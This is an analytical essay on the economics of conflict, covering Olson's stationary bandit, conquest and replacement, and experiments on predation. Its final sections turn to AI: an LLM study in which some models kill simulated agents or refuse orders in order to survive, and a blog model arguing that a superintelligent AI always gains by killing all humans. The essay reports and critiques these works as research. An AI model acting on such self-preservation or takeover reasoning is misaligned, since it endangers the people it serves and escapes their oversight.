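A critic could object that these examples favour peace by making war damaging or risky for both sides. The objection matters for any argument that a powerful AI would bargain with people instead of fighting them. Suppose the territory is worth 100, Ann is 99 per cent certain to win it, and she would lose only 1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 98 to her, so Bob can keep at most 2, however much he would suffer in a war. There are still settlements that both prefer to war, but they all leave Bob with very little. As Ann's risk of defeat and her losses from fighting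 approach zero, the most Bob can keep also approaches zero, and the outcome approaches that of a jungle with no limit on consumption.

Bob may not even be able to rely on the 2. The two farmers kept the peace because a victim could retaliate in every later season, but a victim who has been killed can't retaliate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't protect them.

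Removing a rival also saves the cost of guarding against it. Skaperdas (2006) models two sides that must either rearm every year to keep up their bargaining positions or fight one war, after which the winner never needs weapons again. If the war permanently destroys half the prize, they fight whenever their discount factor is above two thirds. More patient sides are therefore more likely to fight, the opposite of the two farmers' case. But at that threshold each side would spend three quarters of its income from the prize on weapons every year, far more than almost any real state spends, so the two-thirds figure deserves little weight.

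Powell reaches a similar conclusion with less extreme spending. If both sides are very patient and attacking brings no military advantage, at least one prefers war when it would destroy a smaller share of their resources than the two together spend on deterrence. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. If two rivals each spent the world average, about 2.3 per cent of GDP, a war would have to destroy less than that share of their resources to be worth fighting for this reason alone. Few wars between equals destroy so little, but a war against a much weaker side might.

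In all these models, the prize is worth as much to Ann without Bob as with him. This is plausible if she wants his oil field, but not if she wants him to work in it.

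## Why would a conqueror leave anything to the conquered?

A conqueror who wants the conquered to work has a reason to let them live, but that does not determine how much they will keep. In the jungle model, the weak have something only because the strong cannot consume everything. The economist Mancur Olson did not assume that limit, but he still found a selfish reason for rulers to leave their subjects part of what they produce.

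### Bandits who settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, describes a puzzle about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving robber called White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the roving bandits, although he stole from them continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

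Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next gang would take whatever he left. People who expect to lose the harvest plant little, so the bandits find little. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. His subjects keep the rest, so they have a reason to work, and he gets more than he would by roving. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers also slaughter cattle, and switch to sheep when sheep are more profitable, so the comparison is less comforting than Olson intended.

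A stationary bandit has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a share of society's total income large enough to make him care how large that income is. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, first published in 1996, turned this idea into a formal model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, set it out compactly. The ruler chooses a tax rate *t* and an amount *G* to spend on public goods, such as roads, courts and defence, in order to maximise

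*tY* − *G*.

Output, *Y*, falls as the tax rate rises and grows as the ruler provides more public goods. The ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would lose as much revenue from lower output as it would gain from the higher rate. He spends on public goods until his share of the extra output just covers the cost.

Suppose Ann conquers a valley of farmers who work less as the tax rate *t* rises, and so produce 100(1 − *t*) a year. Her revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when the rate is 50 per cent. The farmers then produce 50, and she takes 25 and leaves them 25. If she took 60 per cent, she would get only 24, and if she announced that she would take everything, the farmers would produce nothing for her to take.

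At a rate of 50 per cent, Ann also gets half of any increase in output, so she will pay for a canal that costs 1 only if it raises output by at least 2. She won't build one that would raise it by 1.5, although the valley as a whole would gain.

A ruling group that also earns a living in the valley takes less. If its members earn a third of the valley's after-tax income, they do best with a tax of 25 per cent, because a higher rate would reduce their own earnings by more than it raised in tax. If they earn half or more, they do best by taking nothing from the others. McGuire and Olson call a group that earns this much a super-encompassing interest, and they prove that it will also provide the ideal level of public goods.

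### Patience

Ann could instead take this year's harvest of 50, along with livestock, seed and tools worth another 50. She would get 100 at once, but the farmers could produce nothing afterwards. Taxing them brings in 25 a year forever, starting now, which is worth 25/(1 − δ) today, where δ is her discount factor. That is at least 100 if δ is at least 0.75.

Even a patient ruler may plunder if her hold on power is insecure. If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 but she has a 25 per cent chance each year of losing the valley to a rival, next year's taxes are worth only 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71 per cent, of their face value to her, so she plunders. If the chance of losing the valley is 20 per cent, they are worth 76 per cent and she taxes instead.

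Olson similarly argues that a ruler gains by confiscating any individual asset that would yield less in taxes during his reign than it is worth. Leaving discounting aside, a herd worth 100 that pays 5 a year in taxes is safe only from a ruler who expects to last at least twenty years. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want a long reign, and to favour dynasties, whose rulers may care what their heirs will collect. A ruler would like to promise never to confiscate anything, but nobody in an autocracy can hold him to it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell found behind many wars, and it makes subjects invest less even under a ruler who means well.

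### What the land is worth without its people

So far, the valley has been worthless to Ann without the farmers. Now suppose that after plundering it she can use the land herself, or let it to settlers, for an income of *R* a year from the second year on. Taxing is at least as good as plunder if

25/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + δ*R*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 75/(100 − *R*).

If *R* is 0, this gives 0.75 again. If *R* is 10, Ann's discount factor must be at least 0.83, and if *R* is 20, at least 0.94. When *R* reaches 25, it would have to be 1, which no discount factor reaches, so no amount of patience saves the farmers. More generally, if plunder yields *S* at once and taxation yields a smaller amount *T* each year, the conqueror spares the subjects only if *R* is less than *T* and

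δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *R*).

The replacement condition requires *R* to be less than *T*, meaning that the conquered must bring in more if kept alive and working than whatever would replace them.

Above that point, the more patient Ann is, the more willing she is to clear the valley, because she expects to enjoy the land for longer. If *R* is 30 and her discount factor is 0.9, getting rid of the farmers is worth 120 more to her than taxing them, so they are safe only if clearing the valley would cost her more than 120. If her discount factor is 0.95, the cost would have to exceed 170.

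### Slavery, expulsion and extermination

A conqueror can keep people alive and working by enslaving them instead of taxing them. Suppose Ann could force the farmers to produce 80 a year, and that they need 25 to live on. If guarding them costs 20, slavery brings her 35 a year, and she prefers it to taxation. If guarding them costs 35, slavery brings her only 20, and she does better to tax them.

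Olson uses this reasoning to explain why hunter-gatherers seldom kept slaves: a captive hunter cannot produce enough beyond his own food to support his guards. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts that found slaves almost absent in the simplest societies but fairly common in more advanced agricultural ones. But a captive who is worth nothing as a worker has no protection if his captors want his hunting ground, because they then gain by removing him whenever *R* is positive.

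Slave owners faced the replacement condition too. In the Caribbean sugar colonies of the eighteenth century, many planters thought buying an adult from Africa cost less than raising a child. Deaths on the plantations generally exceeded births, and planters bought more people to make up the difference. As Britain moved towards ending the slave trade, which it did in 1807, workers became harder to replace, so some planters began to reward births and lighten the work of pregnant women.

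Colonial conquest took different forms partly because land and people varied in value. In *Economic theories of dictatorship*, Debs (2010) reports research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showing that European settlers preferred to set up repressive institutions where they could extract income from a dense indigenous population. In the south-eastern United States, the Cherokee and several other nations occupied land that cotton planters wanted. The Cherokee were farmers, so the government could have taxed them. Instead it expelled them in the 1830s, thousands died, and planters used slaves to work much of the land.

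Conquerors have also killed people whose labour they needed. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in 1904 to shoot the Herero or drive them away. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected that the colony needed them as labourers and cattle breeders, which is almost exactly Olson's argument. The German government withdrew the order within months, and the army put survivors to forced labour, but most of the Herero died.

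Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a related doubt, that Olson's argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and Stalin and Mao were not. In Olson's account, Stalin used hidden taxes to take a larger share of output than any other government had managed, and spent much of it on military power. This explains why Stalin took so much, but not why he killed so many people who could have gone on producing.

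### Leaving for another ruler

People who are too weak to resist can also protect themselves by moving away or by keeping little that anyone can steal. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies both ideas, along with Olson's theory, to a powerful AI.

The first follows the logic of Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people who can move choose among towns by comparing their taxes and services. Suppose any of Ann's farmers could move to a neighbouring ruler's land and be as well off there as under a 40 per cent tax at home. Ann then cannot charge more than 40 per cent without losing her subjects. At that rate they produce 60, of which she gets 24 and they keep 36. The threat of leaving reduces her revenue by only 1 and increases what they keep by 11.

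Rivalry between rulers helps their subjects only if each ruler controls separate territory. When several warlords tax the same people, Azfar and McGuire note, both the warlords and their subjects are worse off than with a single warlord. If Ann shares the valley with a second warlord and each sets a tax rate separately, each takes a third of output. Total output falls to 33, each warlord gets 11 and the farmers keep 11. Neither warlord fully accounts for how much a higher tax reduces the other's revenue.

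Geography can also keep conquered people from leaving. Olson cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's finding that the earliest states emerged mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or coasts, where a defeated tribe had nowhere else to support itself. Olson adds that such borders are easier to defend, which lets rulers plan further ahead and gives them more reason to protect their subjects.

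Whether the threat to leave protects the farmers also depends on the replacement condition. If Ann can earn more from the land without them, their leaving saves her the cost of expelling them. A neighbouring ruler who also has a better use for land will not let them in.

### Selling to robbers on credit

The second restraint can work even when the robber does not intend to settle down. Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) studies west central Africa in the late nineteenth century, using the reports of about twenty European travellers. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages that had few guns and could not move away. No government protected the villages from the caravans, which could rob them and escape to the coast.

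Leeson models this as a game in which the village first decides how much to produce. Suppose a caravan earns 5 by staying at home, 8 by trading with a well-stocked village and 12 by plundering it, so a well-stocked village can expect a raid. If the village keeps so little that a raid would yield only 3, the caravan stays at home, and the village is safe but has nothing to trade.

Credit solves this problem, because the villagers can sell goods that do not exist yet. The caravan hands over cloth, tobacco and gin, and comes back later for the ivory and rubber the villagers have collected. If the villagers deliver, the deal is worth 8δ to the caravan, which is more than it earns at home when its discount factor δ is above 5/8. Lending also gives a caravan a reason to protect its debtors from other caravans.

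The weak point is the villagers' promise to pay. In Leeson's model, they pay because the caravan would otherwise return and take what little they have. But he counts the same gain from the cloth and gin whether or not they do the work of collecting the ivory. If defaulting saved them a great deal of work, they would need to own enough to fear a raid, but not so much that the caravan would rather raid than trade. Real caravans could be harsher than those in the model, as when a trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who had failed to repay him.

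The strategy had limits in this case, because villagers who left their rubber in the forest still could not hide themselves. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in his sources for the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, and many after Portugal banned the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and other goods became more important. This fits his theory, though most of the travellers he cites wrote in the later period. Villages whose wealth consisted of livestock and slaves also charged visiting traders a tribute, which helped cover their losses from robbery by caravans.

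The caravans lent because they needed the villagers to hunt elephants and tap rubber. If a caravan could have done this work just as cheaply itself, it would have had no reason to pay the villagers for it.

### Is the bandit's mercy built in?

Ann's decision to stop at 50 per cent and build some of the canals is not built in. It passes the steps test, since it depends on how farmers respond to taxes and on Ann's share of any increase in output. The farmers' survival is much closer to being built in, because assuming that plunder leaves the conqueror with no later income rules out every use of the valley except taxing the people who live there. It is just as plausible that she can graze or settle the valley, and if that pays at least as well as taxing the farmers, they do not survive.

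The amount the farmers keep also depends on Olson's assumption that the tax is proportional to income, as Dixit (2006) points out in *Predatory States and Failing States*. If Ann could instead demand a fixed sum from each family, a farmer who worked harder would keep all the extra. The farmers might produce the full 100, and she could take 75, leaving them the 25 they need to live on. They would work twice as hard and have no more than before. Better methods of extraction can therefore make a conqueror value her subjects more while leaving them no better off.

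Olson's case for public goods has a similar weakness, because he assumes that a ruler's policies don't affect how long he reigns. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, supposedly advised a fellow ruler never to build roads, since they would help his enemies reach the capital. Debs shows that a dictator may deliberately harm the economy by moving officials from post to post so that none of them builds a following. The officials then behave like roving bandits. McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) extends the original model, but its king still keeps power indefinitely without spending anything to do so. The model also still has no explicit time dimension, so it leaves out the patience on which Olson's informal argument depends.

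The theory does well on the failure test once it includes *R*. In the theory, the bandit stops showing mercy when he becomes too impatient or insecure, or when his subjects become easy to replace, and an observer can partly measure each of these conditions.

The theory also makes testable predictions, such as that rulers who expect to lose their territory soon will plunder more. Olson's historical examples support the theory, but he chose them to illustrate what he already believed, so they are weaker evidence than the later behaviour of armed groups in eastern Congo.

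## Do people and simulated agents behave as the models predict?

### Coltan, gold and bandits

Eastern Congo is a good place to test Olson's theory, because the government has lost control of much of it and many armed groups have competed there since the 1990s. Some are militias that villagers formed to defend themselves. Others are regional militias, forces with foreign ties, or Congolese army soldiers working for their own profit. In *On the Origins of the State* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Sánchez de la Sierra studied when such groups settle down and tax people. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. With village elders and people who worked in mining, they reconstructed what armed groups had done in the villages and at 411 mines in every year from 1995.

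The region's two main minerals differ in how easily a miner can hide them. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, leaves the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can stop the porters and take a share. A miner produces at most ten grams of gold a day and can hide it by swallowing it. If bandits go where they can collect taxes, a higher coltan price should draw them to the mines, but a higher gold price should draw them elsewhere.

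In 2000, demand linked to Sony's new PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points over the 1999 level, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Armed groups settled at coltan mines, mainly those near airstrips from which traders flew the ore out. They taxed the ore as it left the mines and provided security. When gold rose sharply after 2006, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Sánchez de la Sierra estimates that doubling the American price of coltan raises an index of taxation, settlement and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and that doubling the price of gold raises a similar index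 in gold villages by 0.33.

These results could easily have gone the other way, since armed groups might have robbed the miners of both minerals or ignored the difference between them. But the evidence depends on people's memories of events up to two decades old. The two booms also came at different times. Militias and foreign-linked forces were dominant during the coltan boom, while army units were much more common when the gold price rose. The effect of the gold price weakens when Sánchez de la Sierra leaves out the army, so some of the difference between the minerals may come from differences between the armed groups.

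Olson expected people to be better off under a bandit who stays. Sánchez de la Sierra measured this with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and new arrivals in each village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under army units, but foreign-linked forces brought no clear benefit. He explains the difference by supposing that some armed groups care about the population as well as their own revenue. This explanation fits the regional militias badly, because they account for most of the gain under militias, yet households considered them legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, barely more than the 17 per cent for foreign-linked forces.

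Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues test the choice between taxing and plundering more directly in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*. A military operation in eastern Congo stopped rebels from taxing certain villages, and the rebels responded by plundering the people they had taxed. This did not happen where the government negotiated with rebels instead, but negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

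An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they can count on regular takings for a long time. One operation is not enough to establish this. In the example of Ann's valley, the operation would be like cutting her yearly tax revenue from 25 to nothing while leaving the value of plunder at 100, and Ann would then plunder however patient she was. The rebels' behaviour is good evidence that the prospect of taxes had been holding them back, but it does not show how patient they had to be for that prospect to restrain them.

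### Paying students to rob each other

Researchers can only estimate what each side in a real war stood to gain, but in a laboratory they set the payoffs themselves, pay them in cash and work out the equilibrium in advance. Abbink, who surveyed the first fifteen or so economic experiments on conflict, warns that the artificial setting may limit what the experiments reveal about the world outside. The payoffs also come straight from the models, so an experiment can show whether people respond to them as the theory predicts, but not whether real robbers and armies face such payoffs.

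Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. The players met in pairs, and each divided an endowment between producing a joint income and fighting over it. The paradox occurs when the gap between the players' incomes is smaller than the gap between their endowments. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, report that it appeared under some of the contest rules. Players also produced less when the rules favoured appropriation.

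Overall, behaviour was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, but players fought somewhat less than the equilibrium predicts. They held back more when they kept the same partner throughout, and more in the sixteenth round than in the experiment as a whole. Durham and colleagues think partners were learning to cooperate.

In the model of swords and walls, better weapons do not always lead to more weapons. Suppose Ann again has 1 unit of labour, but Bob has only 0.1 units of goods to turn into weapons. If a unit of walls cancels at least 1.5 units of weapons, Ann does best to build enough walls to deter him. If walls are weaker than that, complete safety would take too much of her labour, so she builds fewer walls and Bob turns everything he has into weapons. But once a unit of weapons cancels more than about 14 units of walls, Bob needs so few weapons that he keeps some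 of his goods.

Anderton and Carter tested this sequence of no predation, full predation and partial predation in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (1997, published in 2001). The defender moved first, and the attacker saw the defences before choosing how much to spend on predation. Over eight periods the players' choices moved clearly towards the predicted ones, mostly in the first several periods. Few people would guess from the rules that an attacker with excellent weapons should spend less on them, so the model does well on the prediction test.

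### Ten players and a government

Duffy and Kim used larger groups. In each of 30 rounds, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose whether to be producers or predators, which the instructions called Type B and Type A. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. In the model that generated the payoffs, a predator earns

θ/*D*

times as much as a producer, where *D* is the ratio of the producers' defence time to their production time and θ measures how good predators are at taking. With θ set at 3.4, robbery pays better than production unless *D* is at least 3.4. Players chose in steps of 10 per cent. Spending 70 per cent of the time on defence makes *D* about 2.3, which is too low to deter robbery, while 80 per cent makes it 4, which is enough.

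In the predicted equilibrium, seven players rob and three produce, and the producers spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. A producer who switched to robbing would earn $0.38 a round instead of $0.41, because there would be fewer people left to rob.

In the last ten rounds, the three groups averaged 7.47 predators, and producers spent 56 per cent of their time on defence. The groups robbed slightly more than predicted and defended themselves less. Most of the gap came from one group, whose producers spent only 29 per cent of their time on defence and faced an average of 8.5 predators. In two rounds of that session all ten players chose to rob, so there was nothing to take and everyone earned nothing. Across the three sessions, predators made the choice that paid best according to their own forecasts between 82 and 98 per cent of the time, and producers did so between 12 and 49 per cent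 of the time.

Three other groups had an eleventh player who set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as a producer. Duffy and Kim call this player a government. The theory predicts that the government will set defence at 80 per cent and that nobody will rob. In the last ten rounds, defence averaged 79 per cent and the average number of predators was 0.57. Each producer earns $1.20 a round in this equilibrium, but would earn $6 with neither robbery nor defence. All three governments tried to move towards that outcome by lowering defence to 70 per cent, and between four and eight players started robbing.

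The experiment is good evidence that people respond to deterrence, but the government's good behaviour is built in. Unlike Olson's bandit, it could not keep a share of the output for itself, and it could not go back on its announcement. Duffy and Kim also credit the government with preventing free-riding on defence, but nobody could save time by leaving the work to others, because every producer's payoff depended on the producers' average defence. The government seems instead to have helped by getting everyone to expect the same level of defence.

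### When theft costs nothing

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) gave people nearly the same opportunity to steal that Bob had in the first model of robbery. Their subjects could specialise in producing different goods and exchange them, but could also take each other's goods at no cost. Some groups still came to respect property without outside enforcement, while others did not. Members of the successful groups understood the gains from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and acted accordingly. Letting people pay for private protection made outcomes worse on average, whereas in the model of swords and walls protection makes property secure.

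This result counts against the prediction that people will take whatever they can, but not against the deduction, because the subjects would meet again and taking everything had a future downside that Bob never faced. Some may also have disliked stealing. Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, found a similar change over time in a game where people's supplies ran high and low at different times. Many players first tried to take from others, who could resist, with losses to both sides. They later shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, though the instructions had not suggested this.

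*Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* compares human subjects with simulated agents in the same kind of economy. The agents followed simple rules, returning favours and repeating whatever had recently been profitable. With secure property, they behaved much like the human subjects, so the study used them to predict what people would do when theft was possible. The prediction failed because, in five of six sessions, the human subjects invented "mutual taking", in which partners traded by taking goods from each other. The agents could not do this until they were given the convention. They then adopted it and again behaved like the human subjects.

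The first simulation thus failed because its designer had left out an action. By the replacement test, its result depended on which actions the agents could take, not only on how selfish or clever they were.

Giving people another possible action does not always increase cooperation. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) reports an experiment in which people could use their goods to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups and pool their resources did not make them more cooperative. The jungle model leaves out alliances among the weak, but adding them would not necessarily bring peace.

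### Fighting when a deal was possible

Fearon's bargaining range is as wide as the combined cost of a war, whatever each side's chance of winning. If only this width mattered, unequal rivals would be no more likely to fight than equal ones. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that this held in their experiment when an outside mediator proposed the split. When the players made their own demands, conflict was more likely the more unequal their strength. Unequal rivals lack the obvious half-and-half split that equal rivals have, so they have to guess how much the other will demand, and each may demand too much even if both want a deal.

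People can learn to stop fighting, but it may take a long time. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues ran a version of the guns-and-goods game in which the same players met repeatedly. Some groups eventually avoided fighting altogether, often after much fighting, and players first had to signal their peaceful intentions at a cost to themselves. In a version without repetition, allowing losers to destroy resources could reduce the effort players put into appropriation, because winning is worth less when the loser can destroy what the winner would take.

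The two farmers' peace relied on the victim's ability to retaliate, but in Abbink's (2019) experiment on arms races, the player with more weapons could pay to strike the other, almost wiping out the victim's future earnings and ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Deterrence also worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, presumably because a would-be attacker could not be sure of having more. Ann's walls, by contrast, deterred Bob only because he could see them. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not necessarily stop them from arming.

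Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *War and Conflict in Economics*, a broader survey of laboratory and field evidence. They find that the data often confirm the basic implications of conflict theory but also challenge the way economists usually model conflict.

### A combat rule for Sugarscape

Researchers can simulate a whole society of agents on a computer, but they have to write the agents' rules. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, agents live on a grid where sugar grows. Each agent moves to the best free square it can see, collects the sugar there and uses some up. An agent that runs out dies. The basic version has no violence.

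To add combat, Epstein and Axtell divide the agents into two tribes and let an agent move onto a square that a poorer member of the other tribe occupies. The attacker kills the occupant and takes its sugar, up to a cap that the researcher sets. Before moving, an agent rules out any square where a richer enemy nearby could retaliate, then picks the most rewarding of the rest.

Suppose Bob has 10 units of sugar. He can see an empty square with 4 units, and an enemy who has 6 units and stands on a square with 1 more. With no cap on what he can take from the enemy, attacking would bring him 7 units, so he attacks unless another enemy with more than 17 units is close enough to retaliate. If the cap is 2, Bob chooses in the same way, but attacking would bring him only 3 units, so he goes to the empty square and the enemy lives.

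Wealth brings power here, as it does in Jordan's pillage model. Without a cap, a successful attacker also becomes harder to attack and can attack more agents, so an early lead tends to grow. A low cap weakens this effect because most of a victim's wealth disappears.

The rules build in combat, peace within each tribe, and the safety of the rich from the poor. It may still be hard to predict from the rules where the tribes will settle and whether one will die out, just as it was hard to predict that Schelling's coins would separate. But such patterns do not show that people would choose to fight, because the agents cannot propose a truce or refuse to follow the rule.

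### Language models in a world without food

A researcher can describe a simulated world to a language model in words and let the model choose when to attack, rather than write a combat rule. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in a world based on Sugarscape. Agents used up energy by moving or standing still and died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers did not instruct them to survive.

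In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another test, the researchers ordered an agent to fetch treasure and told it that the poison in its way would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
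| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models picked up a survival instinct from human writing. But the rules also made killing almost as attractive as robbery was in the first model of Bob. The instructions listed the energy used by moving, staying put, sending messages and reproducing, but listed none for attacking, and they mentioned no risk of failure. An agent that killed at once could roughly double the time it had left, so attacking follows directly from a wish to live longer. Yet five of the eight models never attacked in this test. Since all eight faced the same rules and the same wording, the differences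 between them must come largely from the models themselves.

It is less clear that the differences reflect a survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku never killed but usually refused to cross the poison. Only GPT-4o behaved as a strong survival instinct would suggest in both tests. The paper also states that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4, which it counts among the larger ones, never attacked.

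The prompt probably contributed too. Masumori and Ikegami told every agent that it could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and the form for each reply had a line for naming a target. They saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", but those prompts still offered the option to attack. An agent that has to fill in that line every turn may consider attacking more often than one that has to think of it unaided, as the human subjects did with mutual taking.

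Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct rather than from playing a game. It is at least as plausible that the model was sensitive to wording and the added sentence suggested a different kind of story. The percentages are also consistent with as few as six trials for each model and prompt, in which case attacks fell from five to one. With so few trials, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

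In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, so they did not attack only when starving. GPT-4.1-mini agents did not attack there either. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments also never varied how much an attacker loses by attacking or how likely an attack is to succeed, so they don't show whether a model that kills when it loses nothing by killing would stop, as Bob does, once robbery loses it more than it gains.

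## Does a model in which an AI may kill everyone show anything?

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that nobody who feared an AI catastrophe had produced a model of one. He did not mind people raising the subject, but he wanted a more convincing case from "the worriers", as the episode notes in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) call them. He pointed out that anyone can inspect the models of COVID and climate change and check them against data. For AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done" after some twenty years of serious discussion.

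In *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined asking, ten million years ago, for a tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, so no trend in the data would have pointed to the invention of weapons. Another commenter offered $300 for a model of how quickly an AI could improve itself, and wanted a check that the model did not also predict disaster in 1982. A third had built a simulation in which alignment improves until the AI's skill at deception outgrows human oversight, at which point alignment collapses. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". A copy of the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum drew the complaint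 that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

A 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the argument for AI catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents a computer model based on that argument. But such a model combines people's estimates of what an AI would do, whereas an economist would want to derive the AI's behaviour from its incentives.

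Economists have since built models, although Jakub Growiec, who works on the subject, finds that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely. In a large enough market, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value. Both models treat AI as a hazard, like a reactor that might explode, and neither includes a reason for an AI to attack anyone. According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a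 downtick in A.I*, Cowen has changed his request and now challenges people who worry about AI to make forecasts that an investor could use.

### An exchange economy with one more choice

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post written in reply to Cowen, does give the AI a motive. Its author starts from the exchange economy, with *n* consumers and *m* goods. Each consumer starts with some of every good and always prefers more of any good to less. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI. Before trade begins, it chooses a number *k*. If *k* is 0, it trades like everyone else. If *k* is 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their endowments. Its budget constraint is

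*p · x*₁ ≤ (1 − *k*)(*p · e*₁) + *k*(*p · e*₁ + *p · e*₂ + … + *p · e*ₙ).

With *k* at 0, this is the ordinary budget constraint. With *k* at 1, the AI can spend the value of everything in existence.

A "Walrasian Existential Risk" equilibrium is a competitive equilibrium in which the AI chooses *k* as well as its bundle. If it kills everyone, the market must clear with the AI as the only consumer.

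The theorem states that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility. The proof takes two lines. If the AI kills everyone, it owns all the goods, and at some set of prices it would choose to keep exactly those goods. If it spares everyone, it cannot end up with more of any good than exists, so it cannot be better off than if it had killed everyone.

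In the example of Ann and Bob's loaves and fish, an AI in Bob's place would reach a utility of 25 by trading with Ann and 100 by killing her. The utility of 100 doesn't depend on prices, because the AI would have nobody left to trade with.

The post allows for a tie, in which the AI gains nothing by killing people because it would get everything it wants anyway. The author warns that "everything it wants" might include all of the Earth's land and atmosphere. But a tie is impossible under the model's stated assumptions. The AI always wants more of every good, and living people always keep something, so killing them always makes it strictly better off. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that extra goods never make the AI worse off. Under that assumption a tie can occur, for instance if the AI has a limit on consumption like the one in the jungle model.

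### "Almost like cheating"

The post concedes that adding a variable for violent seizure "feels almost like cheating", and that agents in most economic models refrain from killing only because the models do not give them the option. It defends the exercise because many people reject the conclusion without saying why. Someone who thinks AI is safe must disagree with at least one of the model's premises, and can be pressed to say which.

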